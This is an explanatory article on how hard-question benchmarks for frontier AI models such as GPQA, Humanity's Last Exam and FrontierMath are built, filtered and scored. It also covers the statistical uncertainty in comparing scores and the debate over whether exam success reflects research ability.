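# What hard-question benchmarks measure about frontier AI models

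## How hard question sets are built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI system's attempts at them. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with nearly every release, and researchers and policymakers use the scores to track how capable the models have become. For years the usual benchmark was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models now answer more than 90% of MMLU correctly. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score so high that it can no longer be used to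 distinguish between them.

Researchers responded by writing harder questions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023. FrontierMath followed in 2024 with problems in advanced mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 with 2,500 questions across academic subjects. When each set was released, the best models failed most of its questions.

Researchers disagree about what a score on a hard question set shows. Some think it measures expert ability. Others think it measures skill at answering prepared questions, which is only part of what an expert does, and some would rather test models on problems that nobody has solved. Much of the disagreement is about how people write, filter and mark the questions.

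### The parts of a question set

The research organisation Epoch AI, in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), describes the typical task as text only, easy to grade, and something human experts can do in several hours. Most questions are closed-ended, meaning that each has one short answer that its author already knows and a program can check. The grader only compares the model's answer with the reference answer in the answer key, so a correct answer loses the mark if the key is wrong.

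To keep out easy questions, the makers of a set test each draft question on current models and keep only the ones the models get wrong. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this filtering for a set of physics, chemistry and biology problems. If the company's internal models did well on a draft, the writer had to change the question or drop it. Low scores on the day of release are partly a result of this filtering. Wang and colleagues concede that it also puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage against models from other companies. And because a model's answers vary between attempts, a model that failed a question during filtering may get it right on the next try without having improved. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI therefore warn against interpreting small changes in scores near zero as progress.

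Experts then review the remaining questions. For FrontierScience, at least one other specialist in the field (two for the longer research problems) checked each question, answer and worked solution, and OpenAI dropped any question on which the writer and reviewer could not agree. OpenAI published 160 of more than 700 questions and kept the rest private as a held-out set. A held-out set helps expose contamination, which occurs when a model has been exposed to a question or its answer before the test, in its training data or through a web search. If a model scores much higher on the published questions than on hidden ones of the same difficulty, contamination is the likely cause. Testing a model closed-book, without access to the internet or documents, prevents contamination through web search but not through training data.

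Marking is automatic wherever possible. For multiple-choice questions, a program looks for the chosen letter. This can fail when a model doesn't put its answers in the required form, which is why Epoch AI recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on four-option questions from GPQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing. For short answers, a second language model can judge whether the answer matches the key, so that 0.5 and ½ both count. Longer work needs a rubric. Each research problem in FrontierScience carries ten points for separate steps. GPT-5 awards the points, and a score of seven or more counts as a success.

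Scores also depend on the harness, the software that sets a model's instructions, tools, memory and budget during a test. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA's hardest subset for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributes the difference to evaluation settings, which it says benchmark runners often do not report. In a larger comparison, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models under two harnesses each on 54 benchmarks, many of which test models working with tools. Scores varied over a range of 45 points with the choice of model and about 9 points with the choice of harness. The leading models on GPQA are now less than 9 points apart.

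Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, gives both for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% of the tasks within four attempts, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it failed every time. Pass@k can overstate how useful a model is, because a benchmark's answer key identifies the right attempt, while a scientist with four different answers and no key has to find some other way to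 choose.

A carefully built and scored question set can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written driving test may have clear questions, a correct key and fair marking, but a person who gets full marks may still be unable to park a car. The test has good construct validity for knowledge of the rules of the road but poor construct validity for driving. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI similarly say that a high score on their own question set, Humanity's Last Exam, would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research unaided.

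### Four kinds of task

Where that line falls depends on what a question requires of the model, and there are four cases worth keeping apart.

The simplest kind of hard question requires the model to recall a fact, which may be very obscure. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, accepts questions about precise historical details and local customs. A solver who knows the fact can answer immediately, but reasoning is little help otherwise.

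In the second, the model solves a new question whose author knows the answer. In one sample problem from FrontierScience, two masses are in a rotating frame, and the solver must find, to a first approximation, where on the axis a third, small mass could be in equilibrium. A solver can work this out from the laws of motion. But the position is one of the five Lagrange points, so a model that has seen the textbook formula can give the answer without deriving it. Whether a question tests recall or problem-solving therefore depends on what the solver has seen before as well as on the wording.

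The third kind is rediscovery, in which a model solves a problem that others have only recently solved, without seeing their solution. Suppose mathematicians publish a proof in June, and testers give the bare statement to a model whose training data ended in March and which has no internet access. The problem was hard enough to occupy researchers, nobody designed it to have a neat answer, and testers can mark the model's work against a known solution. The model has one advantage over the original researchers, because the testers picked a problem they know to be solvable. The test fails if the solution leaked early, in a talk or a draft.

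The last kind of question set consists of open problems, which researchers have publicly posed and which have no known answer. Because there is no answer key, someone has to check the answer itself, usually in one of three ways: a program tests whether a proposed object has the required properties, experts read the argument, or the solver writes the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a machine can verify each step. Epoch AI has built a collection of unsolved mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI, which also makes closed-ended question sets, wrote in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) that the most important benchmark of AI's scientific capabilities is ultimately the novel discoveries it helps generate.

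### GPQA as a worked case

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is mostly of the second kind, with some of the first mixed in. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each, and two groups of people then tried them. Experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average.

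The set is called "Google-proof" because clever people without the right training scored only 9 points above guessing after half an hour of searching. People with that training scored 31 points higher. This is decent evidence that in 2023 the questions took knowledge that a search engine could not quickly supply. But the evidence is about people, and a model trained on most of the web is in a different position from a physicist looking up organic chemistry.

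Model developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. OpenAI reports 96.0% for its GPT-6 Astra, or 190 of the 198 questions, and between 92.6% and 95.3% for the other models in its comparison. The testing firm Vals AI no longer runs the set on new models. Its archived page, *GPQA Diamond*, shows the top three models as of September 2026 within 0.75 percentage points of each other, or about one and a half questions.

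Writers who compare these scores with human experts use two figures, 65% and 70%, often without explanation. The 65% is the result for all 448 questions. The 70% seems to be for the Diamond subset. insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page on a small benchmark-tracking site, gives 69.7% for PhD-level experts on that subset. That matches 138 right answers out of Diamond's 198 questions, and no whole number of right answers out of 448 gives the same percentage, although an average over several people could give almost any figure. It makes sense for Diamond to have a separate figure because questions were included only if the original validators answered them correctly. Those validators' scores on the subset would overstate their accuracy, so a fair baseline needs experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

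The figures for Diamond and the full set still get mixed up. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, another widely used source of scores, describes Diamond as 198 questions on which experts reach 65% and non-experts 34%, but those are the results for the full set. The confusion hardly matters for today's models, which beat both expert baselines by more than 20 points. It mattered a good deal in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 65% matched the experts' result on the full set but fell short of their result on Diamond. Epoch AI measured the same model at 55%, below both baselines.

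### How much of a score is chance

A gap of five points between two groups of experts could also be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to reason about this. Treat the questions in a set as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the authors might have written. A model would get some share *p* of the whole pool right, and its score on the *n* questions actually drawn will scatter around that share. The typical size of the scatter is the standard error:

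$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a GPQA Diamond score of 90%, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 198, or about 2 points. In 95 draws out of 100, the score should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, which here is about 4 points either way. The same formula gives standard errors of about 2 points for the expert score of 65% on 448 questions and 3 points for the expert score of 70% on 198. The 5-point difference between them could therefore be due to chance, even without considering which questions the experts answered.

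Comparing published error bars takes some care because publishers use different intervals. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI report a GPT-5 score of 25.3 ± 1.7 on their 2,500 questions, where 1.7 is 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 95% interval. Epoch AI's main charts show one standard error on each side, so their bars are about half as wide for the same uncertainty.

Comparing two models takes more questions than scoring one, because both scores have sampling error. If the models' results come from separate samples, the error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 1.4 times the error of one score when the two errors are equal. If both models answered the same questions, an analyst can reduce this error by calculating the difference on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so part of the sampling error cancels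 out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the error of the difference equals the error of a single score.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, at the customary 5% risk of a false alarm, the gap has to be 2.8 times the error of the difference. Applied to sets of three sizes, in percentage points, this gives:

| Questions | Score | Standard error | Detectable gap, separate samples | Detectable gap, same questions (correlation 0.5) |
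|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (Humanity's Last Exam) | 50% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 2.1 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 41 (FrontierMath, hardest tier) | 80% | 6.2 | 25 | 17.5 |

The count of 41 questions is inferred from OpenAI's table, where scores of 97.6%, 87.8% and 73.2% on that tier match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41.

A reader who has only two published totals cannot do the question-by-question analysis and has to use the wider of the two gap columns. By that standard, the GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's table are too close to rank the models. They span only 3.4 points, and at scores around 94%, even the same-questions method needs a gap of nearly 5 points to detect a difference reliably. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any effort setting, and picking the highest of several noisy results pushes a score up. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, the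 same table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and Astra at 57.2%. With 2,500 questions, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, though a difference in harness might.

Counting questions leads to the same conclusion without the formula. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If there are five such questions and one model gets all five right, luck alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in sixteen, which misses the usual standard of one in twenty. A model therefore needs a lead of at least six questions. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra leads the next-best models in the table by four problems, 40 to 36, which is too few to pass the test whatever the pattern of right and wrong answers.

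In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest detectable gap is 13.2 points, larger than either figure in the table. He assumes questions of every difficulty from trivial to impossible, which puts the average score near 50%, where the scatter is greatest. Asking each question ten times and averaging the results lowers the gap to 7.5 points. Repetition reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck of which questions are in the set, so beyond a certain point only more questions help. He needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point gap, even with all the randomness in the answers removed. *Music I Care About* (2026), which tests how well models perceive music, found similar results with real models. It drew random subsets from its question pool and found smallest detectable gaps of 8 points at 150 questions, 6 at 300 and 2 at 1,500.

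The formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small question sets and for scores near 0 or 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests in which they knew each model's true ability. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. For a score of 40 out of 41, the formula puts the upper end of the interval above 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 87% to 99.6% for the same score.

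Real evaluations may be noisier still. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. If that held for GPQA Diamond, the 6-point gap in the table would grow to 10 to 15 points, while a model at 90% has only 10 points left to gain.

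## The case that hard questions with known answers measure expert ability

People who build hard question sets argue that research in most academic fields draws on two things an exam can test: deep specialised knowledge and the ability to carry out a long chain of reasoning without a mistake. A chemist who cannot predict how a molecule rearranges on heating will struggle to plan a synthesis, and a mathematician who loses track after twenty steps will not finish a proof. Universities rely on the same idea when they examine doctoral students before letting them start a thesis. On this argument, failing such questions means that a model lacks something research needs, and passing them shows that a model has at least that part of an expert's ability.

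Mathematics suits this argument best. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of its mathematics benchmark, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) point out that mathematics requires long chains of precise reasoning in which each step builds on the one before. One mistake usually ruins the result, so a correct answer at the end of a long derivation is evidence that every step was right. They also note that a program can verify mathematical answers rigorously, while many other fields need subjective judgement or expensive tests.

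Known answers also make marking cheap, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* calls evaluation on its set "low-cost" for that reason. An answer key applies one standard to every company's models, whereas two referees reading a research paper may take weeks and then disagree. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) present a Google DeepMind system for open-ended mathematical research. They argue for broader measures of what such systems can do, but still regard problem-solving benchmarks as the best objective measures of mathematical performance now available.

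### Building Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) applies the argument to as many subjects as possible. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI put it together with nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). To attract contributors, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

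Each contributor had to supply a question, its answer and a detailed explanation of why the answer was right. Questions had to be original, have one answer that specialists would accept, and resist a simple web search. The organisers did not want open-ended tasks, because these could not be marked automatically, and they instructed reviewers to give a score of zero to requests such as "Give a proof of...". This is a real restriction because HLE puts particular weight on mathematics. It tests mathematicians' knowledge but never asks for proofs, which are the main thing they produce.

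The organisers then filtered contributors' drafts by testing them on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested text-only drafts on two other versions of o1 as well. A question that asked for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since one of them was likely to guess correctly. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

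People then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds. In the first, reviewers with a graduate degree in the field scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements, with one to three reviews per question. In the second, the organisers and reviewers they had trained chose which questions to keep. According to the instructions, a review should take about three to five minutes, and reviewers need not check an answer if doing so would take more than five. Reviewers could therefore judge whether a question was clear and demanding, but for the hardest questions they mostly had to trust the contributor's answer. The first release had 2,700 public questions, and 2,500 remained after corrections from the public and paid auditors. A separate set was kept private.

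About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options, and the rest ask for an exact answer. About 14% include an image. Random guessing would correctly answer at most a fifth of the multiple-choice questions, or about 5% of the whole set. GPT-4o scored lower than this at release, at 2.7%, because the filter had removed the questions on which it guessed well.

The test also records how sure a model is. Each model has to give a confidence between 0 and 100% with its answer, on the reasoning that somebody with real expertise knows where it runs out. Phan and colleagues summarise the result as a calibration error. The standard calculation sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, and for each group *b*, with *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *n* answers, compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

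$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right)^2}$$

A model that claimed 90% confidence on every question and got 5% right would have an error of 85 points. GPT-4o had an error of 89 and o1 had an error of 83, so both were close to certain of answers that were nearly all wrong. Filtering probably exaggerates this overconfidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90% confidence answers wrong, and a test made up only of the questions it got wrong would make it look very overconfident. But Grok 2, which the organisers did not use as a filter, had an error of 87, so filtering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

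### A fact and a derivation

Phan and colleagues print a few sample questions, and two of them show how different the demands can be. The first is about hummingbirds, the only birds in their order with a certain pair of small oval bones near the tail. Each is a sesamoid, a bone inside a tendon, like the kneecap. It lies in the broad sheet of tendon where the muscle that pulls the tail down attaches. The question asks how many paired tendons this bone supports.

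This question tests recall, since the general principles of anatomy don't determine the number of tendons. But a bird's tail has a limited number of them, so a random guess from one to five has a fair chance of being right.

The second question comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. It begins with a standard formula for "natural transformations", which are roughly the consistent ways of turning one construction, called a functor, into another. It then defines a "natural cotransformation" by replacing one operation in the formula, called an end, with its mirror image, a coend. The task is to count the natural cotransformations between two objects, one built from the permutations of four items and the other from the permutations of seven.

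To solve this, a mathematician first has to see how the two objects can be treated as functors. The question presents them as ∞-categories, and an ∞-category can be written as a simplicial set, which assigns a set to every whole number *n* along with maps between those sets. The mathematician then has to work out the sizes of these sets. Four items have 24 permutations and seven have 5,040, and the two objects' sets at level *n* contain 24<sup>*n*+1</sup> and 5,040<sup>*n*+1</sup> elements. The coend collects every function from the first object's set to the second's, at every level, and treats two functions as the same whenever the maps between levels link them. The answer is the number of functions that remain distinct. Each step is familiar to a specialist, but the question supplies the definition of a cotransformation, so even a solver who had memorised the textbooks would have to do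 the count.

A computer science question requires the same kind of work on a more familiar object, a network. Two markers sit on neighbouring points of the network. At each step, a process chooses one marker at random and moves it to a random neighbour of the other. The task is to choose, from five classes of networks, the one where every possible arrangement of the markers always becomes equally likely in the long run. A short proof shows that an even spread, once reached, persists on any network. The solver must then find the class in which every network lets the process get from any arrangement to any other. This takes reasoning, although a random guess would be right one time in five.

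All three questions test something experts have, but they differ in how far one correct answer generalises. Knowing about one bone is weak evidence that a model knows about the next, so factual questions measure expertise only by sampling many facts. A completed derivation is better evidence that the model can do the next one, because the method carries over.

HLE's score adds the two together, and results by subject only partly separate them. Phan and colleagues tested a version of o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It got 18.6% of the text-only mathematics questions right and 5.2% of the humanities questions. GPT-4o, which has no such training, got about 2.5% on both. These results would make sense if derivation helped models answer the mathematics questions. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did slightly better in the humanities (10.4%) than in mathematics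 (9.1%), which this explanation does not predict.

Phan and colleagues limit their claim to structured academic problems of this sort. They write that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" and say that the set does not measure creative problem-solving either.

### FrontierMath and its tiers

FrontierMath covers fewer subjects than HLE so that it can test derivation more thoroughly. Besiroglu and colleagues recruited over 60 mathematicians to write original, unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. The answer is usually a large integer or a complicated mathematical object, and reviewers check that a solver who skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing it. In one published example, the solver must construct a degree-19 polynomial with a prescribed structure.

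Two Fields Medalists looked at some of the research-level problems before release. Timothy Gowers said that none was really in his area and that all looked like things he had "no idea how to solve". Terence Tao expected that, without a real expert in the field, solving them in the near term would take a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related area, perhaps working with AI and a lot of algebra software. Six leading models, including o1-preview, each solved under 2% of the problems.

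The test gives models a good deal of room to work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python code, look at the output and change its approach. It can use up to a million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, but the testing software forces it to answer after 660,000. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Nobody marks the reasoning, so a model gets no partial credit for a good idea that fails at the last step, and no penalty if its correct answer rests on a gap in the argument.

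Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers of difficulty. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The builders' argument is strongest for Tier 4, because its problems take so long that they differ from small pieces of research mainly in that their authors have already solved them. Zheng and colleagues quote Epoch AI's description of the tier's 50 problems as "short-term research projects" by professors and postdocs, some of which AI might not solve for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on an early comparison of models, adds that the problems can take experts weeks.

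The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. A review found many errors, and the corrected version has had 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4 since June 2026. Two of the Tier 4 problems are public, which leaves 41 for scoring. OpenAI paid for the set and has access to much of it, and Epoch AI holds back the rest.

### The scores since release

In HLE's initial results, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, but it was one of the models used to filter the questions, so it had already failed almost every exact-answer question once. Models that had no part in the filtering give a fairer comparison. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and on the text-only questions DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% against 7.8% for o1. If the filter had only selected for the particular weaknesses of the models it used, these other models should have done much better, so their low scores support the builders' case.

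Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, scored about half that. A year later, OpenAI's table published with GPT-6 Astra listed four models between 57.2% and 65.0%, but these models had tools. Web search changes the task on a question like the hummingbird one, so the rise from 8.0% to 65.0% reflects both better models and an easier test. HLE still separates the leading models, and it is unclear how close to 100% any model could get, because experts dispute some of the answers in the key.

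Scores on Tier 4 rose much faster. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports that o4-mini had the best score that July, at 6.3%, and that most other leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro led by October with 13%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, up from the previous high of 19%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The scores on the corrected set come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* and from OpenAI's table. Where a source gives only percentages, the problem counts below are calculated from them.

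| System | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | original | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| AI co-mathematician | original | 48% | 23 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | about 75% | 31 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

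Part of the jump from 48% to 75% probably comes from the corrections to the test. Small gains in the table may also be due to luck. GPT-5 Pro took the lead in October 2025 by a single problem. Epoch AI ran it twice, and it solved six problems each time and eight different problems across the two runs.

Epoch AI also raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, after models had begun to run out of tokens, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The larger budget probably explains little of the rise in scores, since GPT-5's score on Tiers 1 to 3 went from 25% to 29% when Epoch AI gave it ten times the budget.

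None of this comes close to explaining a rise from 3 problems out of 48 to 40 out of 41 in about 14 months. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called it the "end of one era, start of another" in a comment quoted in OpenAI's announcement.

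Different models lead on Tier 4 and HLE, which suggests that the two sets don't measure a single expert ability. Astra leads on Tier 4 by about 10 points but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on HLE by about 8. Claude Opus 5 trails Fable 5.1 by nearly 15 points on Tier 4 but by only 1.4 on HLE. The evidence is limited to four models from two companies, which may have tested them differently. The simplest reading is still that HLE tests a wide range of knowledge and Tier 4 tests long derivations, and that a company can improve one much faster than the other.

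### The AI co-mathematician run

The Tier 4 score of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician comes with an unusually full account of how the system achieved it. The system is a harness built around ordinary commercial Gemini models. A coordinating agent discusses the research question with the user and splits the work into parallel streams. Each stream has its own coordinator, which can search the literature, write and run code, or ask a stronger reasoning model for a proof. Other agents review the results and send flawed work back.

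Epoch AI ran the test blind. Its staff typed in the problems and collected the answers themselves, and DeepMind's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's working. The system had 48 hours for each problem and no token limit. It solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no system had solved before, though it missed two that others had solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had solved nine (19%).

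The same underlying model solved nine problems in one harness and 23 in another. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel lines of investigation, the compulsory reviews and the tools. The extra computing probably helped too, since their harness has no token limit and Epoch AI's usual one does, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the harness design. Either way, a model's score in the standard harness can be far below what it can do with more time and better organisation. This gives the builders a reason to be careful with low scores, because the 19% would have been poor evidence that the other 39 problems were beyond Gemini 3.1 Pro.

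Zheng and colleagues also tried the system on 100 unpublished research-level problems of their own, again with answers that code can check. They describe three cases in which the answer depended on reformulating the problem, checking the literature or finding one's own mistakes, all ordinary parts of a mathematician's job. In a problem about geometric tilings, the system turned the core of the question into a logic puzzle that existing software can solve, while the plain models attempted a much harder theoretical argument. A problem in representation theory depended on the exact conditions of certain theorems. The system found the papers and checked them, while the models without literature access fell back on more general theorems that did not quite fit. In a combinatorics problem, reviewing agents caught several logical errors, similar to ones the other models made, before the system gave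 its answer.

The system normally starts by working out with the user what is worth investigating, and it asks for help when it gets stuck. However, the benchmark required a special mode, in which the developers skipped the opening conversation, fixed a single goal ("solve the problem") and blocked all further input.

### What was within reach in October 2025

A single score says how often a model succeeds, but not whether its failures are near misses or problems it could never solve. In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to tell these apart for Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath; Tier 4 was not part of the exercise. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems, and counts how many it had solved at least once as the runs added up:

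| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Here each doubling of the attempts added about one point less than the doubling before. Some earlier evidence had suggested that the gain stays about the same, which would mean that enough attempts eventually solve everything. If the gain kept shrinking at the rate seen here, the next doubling would add half a point and further ones nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50% however often it tried. As a check, Epoch AI drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but GPT-5 solved none of them.

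That check also supports the claim that the answers are hard to guess, which the method depends on. Even a 1% chance of a correct guess on each attempt would be too high, because the chance of at least one correct guess in 32 attempts would be about 28%. At that rate, the extra 1,000 attempts should have produced about ten correct guesses, and they produced none. A model may repeat the same wrong guess, so the attempts are not fully independent, but the real chance looks well below 1%.

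Epoch AI then added every other run it had, from several companies' models. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Most of these problems were solved by several groups of runs, which suggests that the models had similar strengths. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other runs solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, most likely because it was the only one with web search and some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure result. Epoch AI estimated that more attempts could raise the total to at most 70%. It set aside another 10% for faulty problems, which left about 20% of the set out of reach. It called the estimate rough and described the later steps as guesswork.

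According to Epoch AI, a later model that scored higher by solving problems from the known 57% would only have become more reliable, while solving problems that no model had solved before would be a real advance in capability. Epoch AI forecast that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on these tiers, which greater reliability alone could explain. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected set, or about 248 of 285 private problems. That is at least 80 more than all the models of October 2025 had solved between them. This doesn't refute the estimate, which was about the models of its day. By Epoch AI's test it looks like a large gain in capability, but Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in these tiers in the meantime, and a model that answered one of them correctly in 2025 may well have been marked wrong. Since 123 is more than 80, we can't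 tell from the totals alone how much of the gain came from better models rather than better answer keys.

The original version of Tier 4 allows a cleaner comparison because its records list which problems each new system was the first to solve. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four that no model had solved before.

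## The case that answering set questions is not research

A mathematician had already posed and solved each problem that GPT-6 Astra solved on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Critics of hard question sets argue that this removes much of what makes research difficult, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could do research.

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, draws on his own education to argue that answering set questions is not research. He was a straight-A student who could see where a professor was heading and predict the exam questions. When he started a doctorate, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. If something wasn't already in a book, he could only come up with minor variations on known theories, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He describes HLE and FrontierMath as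 "exactly the kinds of exams where I excelled". He thinks AI companies are training obedient students, while breakthroughs come from people like Copernicus, who ask whether everyone else is wrong.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, compare HLE to the bar exam for lawyers. A law student who does well will probably make a competent lawyer, because passing the exam takes much the same understanding as doing the job. They think a language model's good result shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. It might still be unable to advise a nervous client or use judgement in an ambiguous case. They also quote Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who objects that a static test cannot capture people's ability to tackle "previously unimaginable questions". This is true almost by definition, because a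 test can only include questions that someone has already imagined.

### The argument as premises

Put together, the critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The examiner supplies the question.
2. The examiner guarantees that the question has an answer.
3. The examiner decides in advance what counts as finishing.
4. Researchers get none of this help.
5. Therefore, a model could do very well on exams and still lack skills that research requires.

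Someone has to choose a research question, but it doesn't have to be the person who answers it. The examiner supplies the question in HLE and FrontierMath, and many researchers also work on questions that someone else chose. Supervisors give problems to doctoral students, and mathematicians spend years on conjectures that others posed.

Knowing that a question has an answer helps more than it seems to. A solver who knows that a problem has one short answer can drop any approach that is getting messy. A researcher may spend a year on a question that rests on a false assumption, such as how to prove a conjecture that turns out to be false. But some researchers can also expect an answer. A chemist measuring the melting point of a new compound can usually expect to find one.

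A model finishes an HLE question when it gives an answer and a confidence level. A researcher has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, whether a partial result is worth publishing and when to give up. Formal proof is an exception, because a mathematician whose proof passes every check in Lean knows it is complete, though not whether the theorem was worth proving. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* similarly objects that HLE does not test whether a model can handle ill-defined problems. It also suggests that the prize money may have encouraged questions "hard for hardness' sake".

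So the fourth premise is too strong as stated, since researchers sometimes get some of this help. The conclusion still holds, because it is only that exam skill *could* exist without research skill, or the reverse. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the critics offer less evidence on it.

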